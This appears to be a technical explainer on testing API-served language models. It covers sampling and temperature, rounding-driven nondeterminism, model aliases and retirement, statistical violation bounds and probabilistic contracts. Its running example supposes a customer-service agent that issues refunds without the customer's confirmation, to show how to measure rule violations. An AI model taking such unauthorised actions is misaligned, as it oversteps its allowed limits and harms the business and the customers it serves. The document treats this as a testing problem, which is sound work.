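# Specifying and testing the behaviour of language models served through an API, when outputs are random and versions change

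## What is being tested when a model is served through an API

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece is. Developers have built chat assistants, translation services and coding tools on this operation. Most organisations that use the strongest models send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of running the models themselves. They do this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply. The provider keeps and runs the model, and charges by the amount of text sent and returned.

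Conventional software testing assumes that the same input gives the same output and that the program changes only when someone on the team changes it. Neither assumption is safe for a language model served through an API, because the reply to an identical request can differ between calls and the provider can change what a model name refers to. Before anyone can specify what such a system must or must not do, and test whether it complies, they need to know what the system consists of.

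An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can look up an order, issue a refund, or pass the case to a human. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model produces text, the program carries out any tool command in that text and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent must not issue a refund until the customer has confirmed it. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent may look up the order, propose a refund of £40 and wait for her answer. If it looks up the order and sends the £40 straight away, it has broken the rule, even if she would have said yes.

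### From request to reply

The request that the shop's program sends contains the customer's message, the name of a model, the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the three tools, and sometimes a few settings. The provider's software joins all this into one text and splits it into tokens, the units in which the model works. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

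For the text so far, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores, so that the leading token takes nearly all the probability; a high one evens them out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work this through for a support agent much like the shop's. Their toy vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for a possible next move, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

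| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The routine that now picks a token, the decoder, usually samples. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token in whose stretch the number lands. At a temperature of 1, then, about 64 in 100 identical requests would begin with an order lookup and about 2 in 100 with a flat denial. The scores are the same every time; only the draw differs. Two common settings trim the list before the draw: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A decoder can also skip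 the draw and always take the top token, which goes by the name of greedy decoding. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of zero generally treats it as a request for greedy or nearly greedy decoding. (Even then the replies of a hosted model can vary, for numerical reasons inside the provider's machines.)

The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Small uncertainties add up over these steps. If the model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, the chance that a sampled reply follows the top token at every step is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most departures will be harmless, such as "sorry" in place of "apologies". But each token becomes part of the text from which the next ones follow, and in an agent some of that text is commands. As Hydari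 and Iqbal point out, a difference of one token can lead to a different tool call and so to a different outcome for the customer. In the shop's case, one early token can determine whether the reply is "Shall I refund the £40?" or a command that refunds it.

The caller gets back the text, any tool commands and a token count for billing, but cannot see the weights, the random draw or the hardware. Some APIs have offered a partial view of the probabilities, and for years most let the caller set the temperature, but that has been changing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In July Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings of its Gemini API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of 21 October 2026 removed all three, so a request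 that includes any of them returns an error. Testers of models like these cannot follow the old advice to set the temperature to zero before testing, and have to accept the randomness the provider has chosen.

When an API hides its output probabilities, testers have to estimate them by sending the same input repeatedly. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) did this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, sending each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and counting how often each answer came back. Testers today can do the same, though they often cannot set the temperature.

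### The layers behind the reply

Hydari and Iqbal observe that sampled text is fully determined once the weights, the input text, the decoding procedure, the numerical environment and the state of the pseudo-random generator are fixed. An API customer controls only the input text, and not always all of it. The rest belongs to layers that other people run, which are worth distinguishing because they change at different times and for different reasons.

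The weights are the innermost part of the system. They are the billions of numbers produced by training, and they determine the scores for any given text. In the strict sense, "the model" means the weights.

The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the weights and return the text. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the request router, the safety classifiers (which screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic among its parts. A provider can change the stack without changing the weights. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 February 2026 says that GPT-5.2 runs about 40% faster on an optimised stack, with the model and weights unchanged. Serving stacks also differ between companies. Anthropic's models are available from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and each such address for a given model is called an endpoint. Two endpoints can run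 the same weights but return different distributions of replies.

The settings and instructions that the provider supplies are also being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol has six levels of reasoning effort, which govern how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The default is "medium", as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* specifies. A provider may also place its own text ahead of the customer's, though evidence on this is thin. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user assumes that non-public instructions come before the first user message and asks only that they stay fixed, but this is not confirmation from the company. Other provider-side processes are documented. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs checks for misalignment alongside agent work in supported requests, and these can stop a conversation for review. If that happens halfway through a refund, the shop's customer sees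 the agent behave differently, whatever the weights would have produced.

The outermost layer is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and settings that turn a model into an application. The shop controls this layer. It writes the standing instructions, decides which earlier messages to include, and writes the code that extracts tool commands from the model's text. To enforce the refund rule, the shop could rely on an instruction ("always ask first"), or it could have its code block any refund command until the customer's yes has been recorded. Under the second design, the model may attempt premature refunds as often as before, but the customer will never see one go through. A test of the model alone and a test of the whole agent would then give different results, both correct, so anyone reporting a result has to say which was tested.

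Sometimes the provider also runs the harness, so customers can't freeze it as they could when they ran it themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API, in which it runs the harness, including orchestration, recovery and the compaction of long conversations. Seven weeks later it changed how compaction works by default.

Outside all of these layers are the external systems and data that the tools use. An order database may return different results on Monday and Tuesday, and an agent that reacts to the difference has not itself changed. A tester can remove this source of variation by using recorded or simulated tool responses, as Hydari and Iqbal recommend, but has no equivalent way to remove variation from the provider's layers.

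### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

The customer knows the model's name. That name may identify a snapshot, which is a model version that the provider presents as unchanging, or it may be an alias, which the provider may point at a newer version. Ma and colleagues recount that by November 2023 OpenAI had updated the model behind `gpt-3.5-turbo` twice, with no visible sign to developers who used that name.

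A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. A date used to be a good sign of a snapshot, as in `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, whereas `gpt-4o` is an alias. But Anthropic has left dates out of snapshot names since its Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest dated one. The only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, `gpt-5.6-sol`, is also undated, and `gpt-5.6` is an alias for it. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot but says in the same entry that the underlying model "will be regularly updated", so it is an alias in the sense used here.

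Providers differ in how firmly they promise that a model will not change. Anthropic makes the firmest promise, saying that the underlying model "remains constant for the lifetime of that ID" and that the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". OpenAI describes the purpose of snapshots, which let customers "lock in a specific version" so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Google writes that its stable models "usually don't change", but does not define "usually".

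Anthropic makes the firmest promise of the three providers, but it says that the serving infrastructure can change under a fixed model name and that such updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". Since that infrastructure includes the sampling logic and the safety classifiers, the guarantee covers the computation of the scores better than it covers the reply the customer receives. OpenAI states no such limit on its model page, but in September 2026 it fixed an image-handling bug in two models without changing their names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. This gap is important for behavioural testing because the shop's rule concerns what the agent does, and none of the three providers fully guarantees that this will stay the same.

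Providers also withdraw snapshots. They first announce the withdrawal, which is called deprecation, and then carry it out, which is called retirement or shutdown. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a minimum of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. These periods are short compared with the life of most business software. Anthropic deprecated `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, a snapshot dated September 2025, on 30 September 2026 and retired it two months later.

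How a provider handles requests that still use a model's old name matters at least as much as the notice it gives. At Anthropic such a request fails with an error, so the shop's agent stops working and somebody notices. Google's *model versions*, the documentation for its cloud platform, describes the same behaviour for retired models there. On Google's Gemini API, however, a different model may answer the request. Google released `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May 2026 and used that name in its documentation as the example of a stable model. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began automatically routing requests for it to `gemini-3.6-flash`. An application that had pinned the stable name, as Google advises for production, kept receiving answers, but they now came from the newer model.

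### What a test result refers to

Suppose the shop's developer runs the broken-kettle conversation once, from the customer's complaint to the end, and the agent waits for a yes before it refunds. One such complete attempt is a trial. It shows that the agent can behave correctly, but little more, because the rule covers the whole distribution of things the agent might do and a trial is one draw from it. If the agent refunds without asking in 2 conversations out of 100, a single trial will still pass 98 times in 100, and a shop that handles a thousand such conversations daily should expect about twenty unconfirmed refunds a day.

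More trials would give the developer a better estimate of that distribution, but only as it was while she was testing. The distribution depends on the weights, the serving stack, the provider's settings and the harness, and she controls at most the harness. If she had tested the agent on `gemini-3.5-flash` on 7 October 2026, even ten thousand trials without a failure would have described a model that was no longer served under that name the next day.

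## Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation in a model's replies comes from sampling, which is deliberate. Whoever runs the decoder could make the sampling repeatable by storing the seed, the number from which the pseudo-random generator starts. The rest of the variation is an unintended result of rounding inside the provider's machines, and it remains under greedy decoding.

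Variation from sampling and variation from rounding look alike from outside, and setting the temperature to zero does not reliably separate them, because a service may accept the setting and ignore it. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts temperature and top-p settings without an error, but they have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which models sat a graduate economics exam, checked this by sending the model the same prompt twice at a temperature of zero. Both final answers were correct and identical, but the derivations differed and the reasoning-token counts were about 13% apart. A tester who believed that sampling was off would have attributed these differences to rounding.

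### How rounding changes the text

The best-known demonstration of unintended variation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

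The cause begins with rounding. Computers store fractional numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, so the order of addition changes the answer. Real machines work in binary and keep more digits, but BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, stores only 7 bits of fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Computing a single logit involves adding up many long lists of numbers.

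The order of addition depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the graphics processor (GPU). Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. With a large batch, the kernel can give each GPU core whole sums to compute, but with a small one this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order. If the shop's customer sent the same complaint about her kettle at noon and at midnight, the model could therefore compute slightly different logits.

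A kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request is the same whatever else is in the batch. Most kernels are not, and Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at a temperature of zero. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same replies, but no single customer controls the set. The lab disputes an older explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone twice as a control before running it in a batch. The top token never differed between the two solo runs, which supports the lab's account.

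A difference in the last digit changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared solo runs of a small Qwen model with batches of 32 at 32,640 positions. The top token changed at 62 of them (0.19%), all among the 1,405 positions where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example from two runs in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%; in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

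If each token independently had that 0.19% risk of changing, a 1,000-token reply would have about an 85% chance of at least one change. After the first change, the two replies can diverge even without further rounding differences.

### How far results move

Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the standard deviation of its reply length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

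AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, although over 90% of its replies diverged somewhere. So individual replies can change a lot while the average over many tasks hardly moves. A single greedy run is weak evidence about any one task, which matters for the shop's refund rule because it can fail on one task.

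In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times per set-up, each on a single GPU with batches of 2 to 16, and compared the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most (the abstract says 0.1 to 0.9). The logits varied about equally across the whole range of probabilities, so the pattern comes from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the difference between their logits changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.05, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.0125 and one of 0.99 by about 0.0005.

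Rounding also affects sampled replies because it shifts the probabilities from which the decoder draws. It is less clear whether the shift is large enough to matter in a test. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem and found that average accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points across set-ups, which they attributed largely to limited precision. But with 16 answers to each of 30 problems, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 answers per problem, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation in BF16 fell to 0.4 points, lower than in FP32. Chance could explain most of this variation.

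The measurements also disagree on which conditions cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect of batch size between 2 and 64. The last pair also found that the effect of batching varied with text length. Batching did not affect their model on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but on 384-token texts in a batch of 8, the gap between the leading logits changed at more than half of the positions. Someone who had tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the system was deterministic.

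### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant. He replaced the operations that involve long sums with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman replies came out identical. But replies took longer to generate. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with his first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, LMSYS's open-source program for serving models, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

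One customer's need for determinism may also slow other customers' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed determinism to a batch of ten that did not forced all eleven onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Newer designs reportedly reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that fast, ordinary kernels always run on controlled shapes, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an added delay of only about 1.8%, but that is the developers' figure for their own system.

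Conditions other than batch size also vary. For example, a server may process a long prompt in chunks, or reuse stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. *Vosti* (2026) varied these conditions along with batch size, and found mismatched logits in both SGLang's deterministic mode and the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program. LMSYS had described SGLang's mode as fully deterministic based on its own tests, but such a claim is reliable only for the conditions tested.

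Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller. With FP32, Yuan and colleagues saw only 2.2% of the DeepSeek model's MATH500 replies diverge, but memory use and running time doubled. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%, but neither method guarantees identical replies.

Training can also reduce the number of near-ties. During fine-tuning, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty whenever the gap between the two leading logits fell below twice the near-maximum rounding noise they had measured. On school mathematics problems, the share of replies that differed between solo and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining differences occurred at gaps as wide as before, so the worst case had not improved. The model was small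 by current standards, with half a billion parameters, and the benefit did not extend to programming tasks.

All these remedies require control of the kernels, the number format or the weights, so an API customer can use a deterministic mode only if the provider offers one.

### Determinism, reproducibility, consistency and correctness

An installation is deterministic if the same request, with the same seed if the decoder samples, always produces the same output. A result is reproducible if someone who repeats the test elsewhere or later also gets it. A server with batch-invariant kernels can be deterministic without its results being reproducible, because a different GPU or software version may add floating-point numbers in a different order, which can change the output.

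"The same result" also needs a definition. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish bitwise determinism, where every output is identical, from distributional reproducibility, where outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gives an example close to distributional reproducibility. GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, wrote test cases for 43 requirements in three runs. The test cases could differ from run to run, but the success rate was close to 96% each time. An API customer can realistically hope for this kind of reproducibility.

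A further requirement is consistency under rewording, which means that requests with the same meaning should get equivalent replies. Even a perfectly reproducible agent might ask for confirmation when a customer writes "my kettle arrived broken" but give a refund immediately when she writes "kettle broken on arrival". *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered prompts at a temperature of zero. With the altered prompts, the proportion of distinct outputs rose from about 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for the smaller llama3.1-8b. These figures include replies that differed only in wording, so they overstate how often the substance changed.

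An agent can be deterministic, reproducible and consistent and still be wrong. For example, an agent that refunds every customer immediately, however they phrase the complaint, has all three properties but breaks the shop's rule every time.

### Whether testers should want determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism should not be the default aim. A language model defines a distribution over replies, and a test that forces one reply per prompt hides the others. Suppose that, at the decisive point in the kettle conversation, the model gives a probability of 0.98 to asking the customer and 0.02 to issuing the refund. Greedy decoding will ask in all 1,000 trials. With sampling, the same agent will break the rule by issuing the refund in about 20. Greedy decoding can also overstate the failure rate. If the refund has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding will issue it every time,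 while sampling will issue it only about half the time.

They report that deterministic runs underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, which appeared only when they took many samples and varied the prompts. Because they changed both, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to greedy decoding. The objection also doesn't apply to this prompt if the shop uses greedy decoding for its customers, since a greedy test then measures what they would get. Another customer's wording might still make the refund the most likely answer.

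The case for determinism comes from debugging. Suppose that in the 37th of 50 trials, the model issues a refund without asking. The developer rewrites the instructions and the next trial passes, but at a failure rate of 1 in 50 it would very probably have passed without the change. To find out what went wrong, she needs to reproduce the failure. Horace He rejects as "defeatism" the idea that a little more nondeterminism is harmless in an already probabilistic system. Joshi and colleagues themselves grant that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

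A deterministic system can still sample. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request. The software uses the seed to compute a random amount for each candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. A tester can run 1,000 seeds to see the distribution of outputs, then rerun any seed that produced a failure. Hydari and Iqbal similarly recommend seeded runs for diagnosis and repeated runs for measuring how the system behaves in production.

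Customers of a hosted API usually can't make its replies fully repeatable. Some APIs have accepted a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that providers may promise only best-effort determinism. The shop's developer may never be able to reproduce a failure, so she should save the full record of every trial, including the request, the reply, the tool commands and what the tools returned.

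## Stating a behavioural constraint for random outputs

The shop's rule is that the agent must never issue a refund before the customer has confirmed it. One premature refund shows that the agent can break the rule, but no number of clean trials can prove that it never will. Suppose the developer runs 300 trials and sees no violation. An agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 conversations would also pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), and one that breaks it once in 10,000 would do so 97% of the time. More trials would let the developer rule out lower violation rates, but not every rate above zero.

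The claim that a sampled model never writes a refund command is usually false. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoder trims the list of candidates, any refund command the model could write has some chance of appearing, though that chance may be too small for anyone to notice. A testable constraint therefore has to state how small the violation rate must be, and for which inputs.

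### Averages, worst cases and runs of use

Let v(x) be the violation rate on input x, where an input is the starting conditions of a trial, such as a particular complaint about a particular order. The simplest constraint requires the average of v(x) to be at most ε over a distribution of inputs that the developer chooses, such as the complaints the shop received last month. The developer can convert ε into an expected number of incidents. At a thousand conversations a day, an ε of 1% allows an average of ten premature refunds a day.

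An agent can have a low average violation rate and still fail more often than not for a small group of customers. Suppose that 99% of complaints are ordinary, and the agent breaks the rule on these 0.1% of the time. The other 1% contain a demand such as "just give me my money back", which the agent often treats as consent to a refund it has not yet proposed. On these it breaks the rule 60% of the time. The average violation rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.7%, so the agent meets the 1% bound.

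The agent fails a per-input bound, which requires v(x) ≤ ε for every input in a stated set. With ε at 1%, its violation rate on the demanding messages is 60 times the limit. The average violation rate depends on the mix of inputs. If a faulty batch of kettles raises the share of demanding messages from 1% to 5%, the average rises to 3.1%, although the agent has not changed. An agent that met the per-input bound would meet the average bound under any mix of inputs from the stated set.

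A bound on the average violation rate also limits how many inputs can have a high rate. By Markov's inequality, if the average is at most ε, the share of traffic with a violation rate of c or more is at most ε/c. An average of 1% therefore allows up to 2% of conversations to have a violation rate of 50% or more. Whether the shop can accept that depends on who those customers are and how much a violation harms them.

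The per-input bound covers endlessly many possible customer messages, but a tester can try only some of them. She can run repeated trials on a fixed list of difficult wordings and make a claim about each one, but she needs a further argument to extend those claims to wordings she has not tried.

A third form sets a minimum probability that k consecutive uses are all free of violations. If each use independently has a violation rate v, that probability is (1 − v)ᵏ. For the agent above, the chance of a day with a thousand conversations and no premature refund is 0.993¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 0.1%. To raise that chance to 95%, the shop would need a violation rate of about 1 in 19,500. When the k uses are repeated trials of one task, the average of this probability over tasks is pass^k.

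### Constraints that no single reply can break

Some requirements concern the distribution of outputs. The shop might require the agent to refuse refund requests equally often whether customers write in fluent or broken English. If r₁ and r₂ are the two refusal rates, the constraint could be |r₁ − r₂| ≤ 0.02. An agent that refuses 8% of the first group and 14% of the second violates this constraint. Nobody could tell from a single conversation, because each refusal might look reasonable.

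To test this constraint, the developer could write pairs of complaints that describe the same order and the same fault and differ only in the quality of the English. Real complaints from the two groups may also differ in merit, which could explain unequal refusal rates. Equal rates do not show that the agent behaves well, because an agent that refuses half of all valid requests in both groups meets the constraint. The developer therefore needs a second constraint on how often the agent refuses a customer who is entitled to a refund.

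### What a complete specification names

Two testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same agent if a requirement omits details and they assume different ones. A complete specification for the refund rule might read as follows.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A random sample of August's complaints, plus a fixed list of 40 difficult wordings, all with simulated order data |
| Settings | The current standing instructions and tools, "medium" reasoning effort, the provider's default sampling |
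| Acceptable outcomes | The agent asks for confirmation, passes the case to a human, or explains why no refund is due; it refunds only after a yes to a stated amount |
| Checker | Code that compares the time of each refund command with the time of the customer's yes; a human decides unclear replies |
| Threshold | A violation rate of at most 0.5% on average over the sample, and at most 2% on each listed wording |
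| Confidence | 95% for each of the two claims |
| Version and dates | `gpt-5.6-sol` through OpenAI's own API, tested from 5 to 7 October 2026 |

Under the entry for acceptable outcomes, a refund issued when the demanding customer says "Just give me my money back" counts as a violation, because the customer has not said yes to a stated amount. Without the entry, one tester could have treated the message as confirmation while another recorded a violation, and their violation rates would have differed by most of the 0.7%. The entry also lists several acceptable replies, because a test that accepted only one exact sentence would fail the agent for harmless variation.

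The threshold limits how often the agent may break the rule, while the confidence level limits how often the test would approve an agent that exceeds the threshold.

### Contracts for components that behave randomly

Software engineers have long written specifications as contracts. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes what a component may assume about its surroundings and G describes what it must then do. A component satisfies the contract if every run that fits A also fits G. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop's. The agent may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and it must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies bad data, the agent does not break the contract by issuing an excessive refund.

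The 2026 proposals for language models build on probabilistic versions of this idea, which go back to *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011). The central definition had already appeared in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008), written for aerospace and car manufacturers that buy components from suppliers. Their contract includes a probability distribution for some of the component's inputs and leaves the other inputs open. A component satisfies the contract at level β if, with probability above β, the random inputs take values for which it meets its guarantee whatever the open inputs are. A manufacturer could state the distribution and ask a supplier for a component that behaves correctly in 90% of runs.

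This definition averages over the random inputs and takes the worst case over the open ones. For the refund agent, the decoder's random draw could be a random input and the customer's wording an open one. The definition is stricter than a per-input bound, because a draw counts as good only if no wording would lead to a violation with it. Suppose each of 10,000 wordings has a violation rate of 0.1%, and violations occur independently across wordings. Every wording meets a 1% per-input bound, but only about 0.005% of draws are good for all 10,000.

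The 2011 article covers reliability and availability, and reduces the question of whether a component satisfies a contract to standard verification problems. This requires a formal description of the component, which an API customer does not have. The calculations are hard even for conventional control systems. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) notes that exact formulas for probabilistic constraints exist for only a small set of models, and uses cautious approximations for the rest.

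*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts contracts to language-model agents. These contracts contain preconditions, invariants (conditions on the agent's state), "governance" constraints on its actions, and recovery mechanisms. Invariants and governance constraints can be hard, meaning a single violation breaches the contract, or soft, meaning the agent may break them briefly if it then recovers. In the shop's contract, the refund rule would be a hard governance constraint and a professional tone would be a soft invariant.

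Bhardwaj defines compliance with three parameters, p, δ and k. Provided the preconditions hold at the start, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if it meets two requirements:

- with probability at least p, it obeys every hard constraint at every step;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share returns to 1 − δ or more within k steps.

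Here k is a time limit for recovery and is unrelated to the k in pass^k. The hard requirement is a bound over consecutive uses, where each step of a session is one use. But the definition doesn't include a distribution of sessions, so p has no definite value until someone specifies the distribution. For example, if we count only the refund rule, the shop's agent satisfies the hard requirement with p = 0.999 on ordinary complaints but only p = 0.4 on demanding ones.

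The case for recovery rests on a short calculation. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the chance that at least one goes unrepaired is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 5%. Bhardwaj describes this as turning 36.6% compliance into a 95% guarantee. However, the 36.6% counts only sessions without violations, while the 95% also counts sessions in which the agent repaired every violation. An agent can return to a professional tone after a rude sentence, but it cannot restore compliance by apologising after the £40 has left the shop's account.

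Bhardwaj tested the framework on his own benchmark, in 1,980 sessions across seven models. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, so a "hard" constraint in these contracts can still be violated, and the label marks how serious a violation is. He also reports that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, concede that this comparison is lopsided, since an agent without a monitor cannot report such violations.

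The sequel also supplies the missing distribution. It defines a certificate as a lower bound on reliability, together with the bound's assumptions and scope. The scope consists of the distribution of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents connect. A certificate applies only within that scope, so a model upgrade invalidates it.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, focuses more on how a company writes and maintains a contract. Song's contract has five parts: the context and preconditions, the range of inputs, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits on cost, time and tool use. It also distinguishes missing evidence from a negative finding. If the order lookup times out, the agent must not conclude that the order does not exist. It must withhold a decision or pass the case to a human, and name the missing information.

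In Song's scheme, a verdict can be pass, fail or, if the checker could not decide, indeterminate. Song counts indeterminate trials as failures under safety rules, but under quality rules leaves them out of the total and reports them separately. If 100 trials of a quality rule produce 82 passes, 3 failures and 15 indeterminate verdicts, the pass rate is 96.5% without the indeterminate trials and 82% with them, so the agent meets a 95% target only if they are left out.

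For safety rules, Song's sample contract requires an agent to pass all k replayed trials. Passing does not show that the agent will never break a rule, because an agent with a 1% violation rate passes ten replays of a scenario about 90% of the time. Song illustrates the method with two cases and states that neither is a controlled experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how much the method improves an agent.

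### Combining steps

Many constraints concern a sequence of steps. Testing each step separately does not establish how often the whole sequence succeeds, unless the steps fail independently. Suppose that handling a refund takes ten steps and that each goes right in 90% of conversations. If the steps fail independently, all ten go right in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of conversations. Otherwise, the figure can be anything from 0 to 90%.

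Both extremes are easy to construct. If the same 10% of conversations go wrong at every step, the other 90% succeed completely. If each conversation goes wrong at exactly one step, and a tenth of them go wrong at each, then every step still works 90% of the time but no conversation succeeds. In general, for m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

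and no tighter bounds are possible from the separate rates alone.

The uncertainty shrinks as the steps become more reliable, so the range matters most for components that fail often. With ten steps at 99% each, the overall success rate is at least 90%, and it would be 90.4% if the steps were independent. Wrongly assuming independence therefore overstates the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

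Multiplication is also exact, however the steps depend on one another, when each step's success rate is measured only in conversations where all earlier steps succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that all steps succeed equals the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Ten such rates of 90% therefore give an overall rate of 35%. Testing step seven alone on tidy inputs that the developer wrote herself does not give her this conditional rate.

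Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, together they satisfy the combined contract at level β₁β₂. The theorem requires the components to have separate, independent random inputs, and neither component may produce an input that the other's contract treats as random. In an agent, each step usually takes the previous step's output as input, so the theorem does not apply directly.

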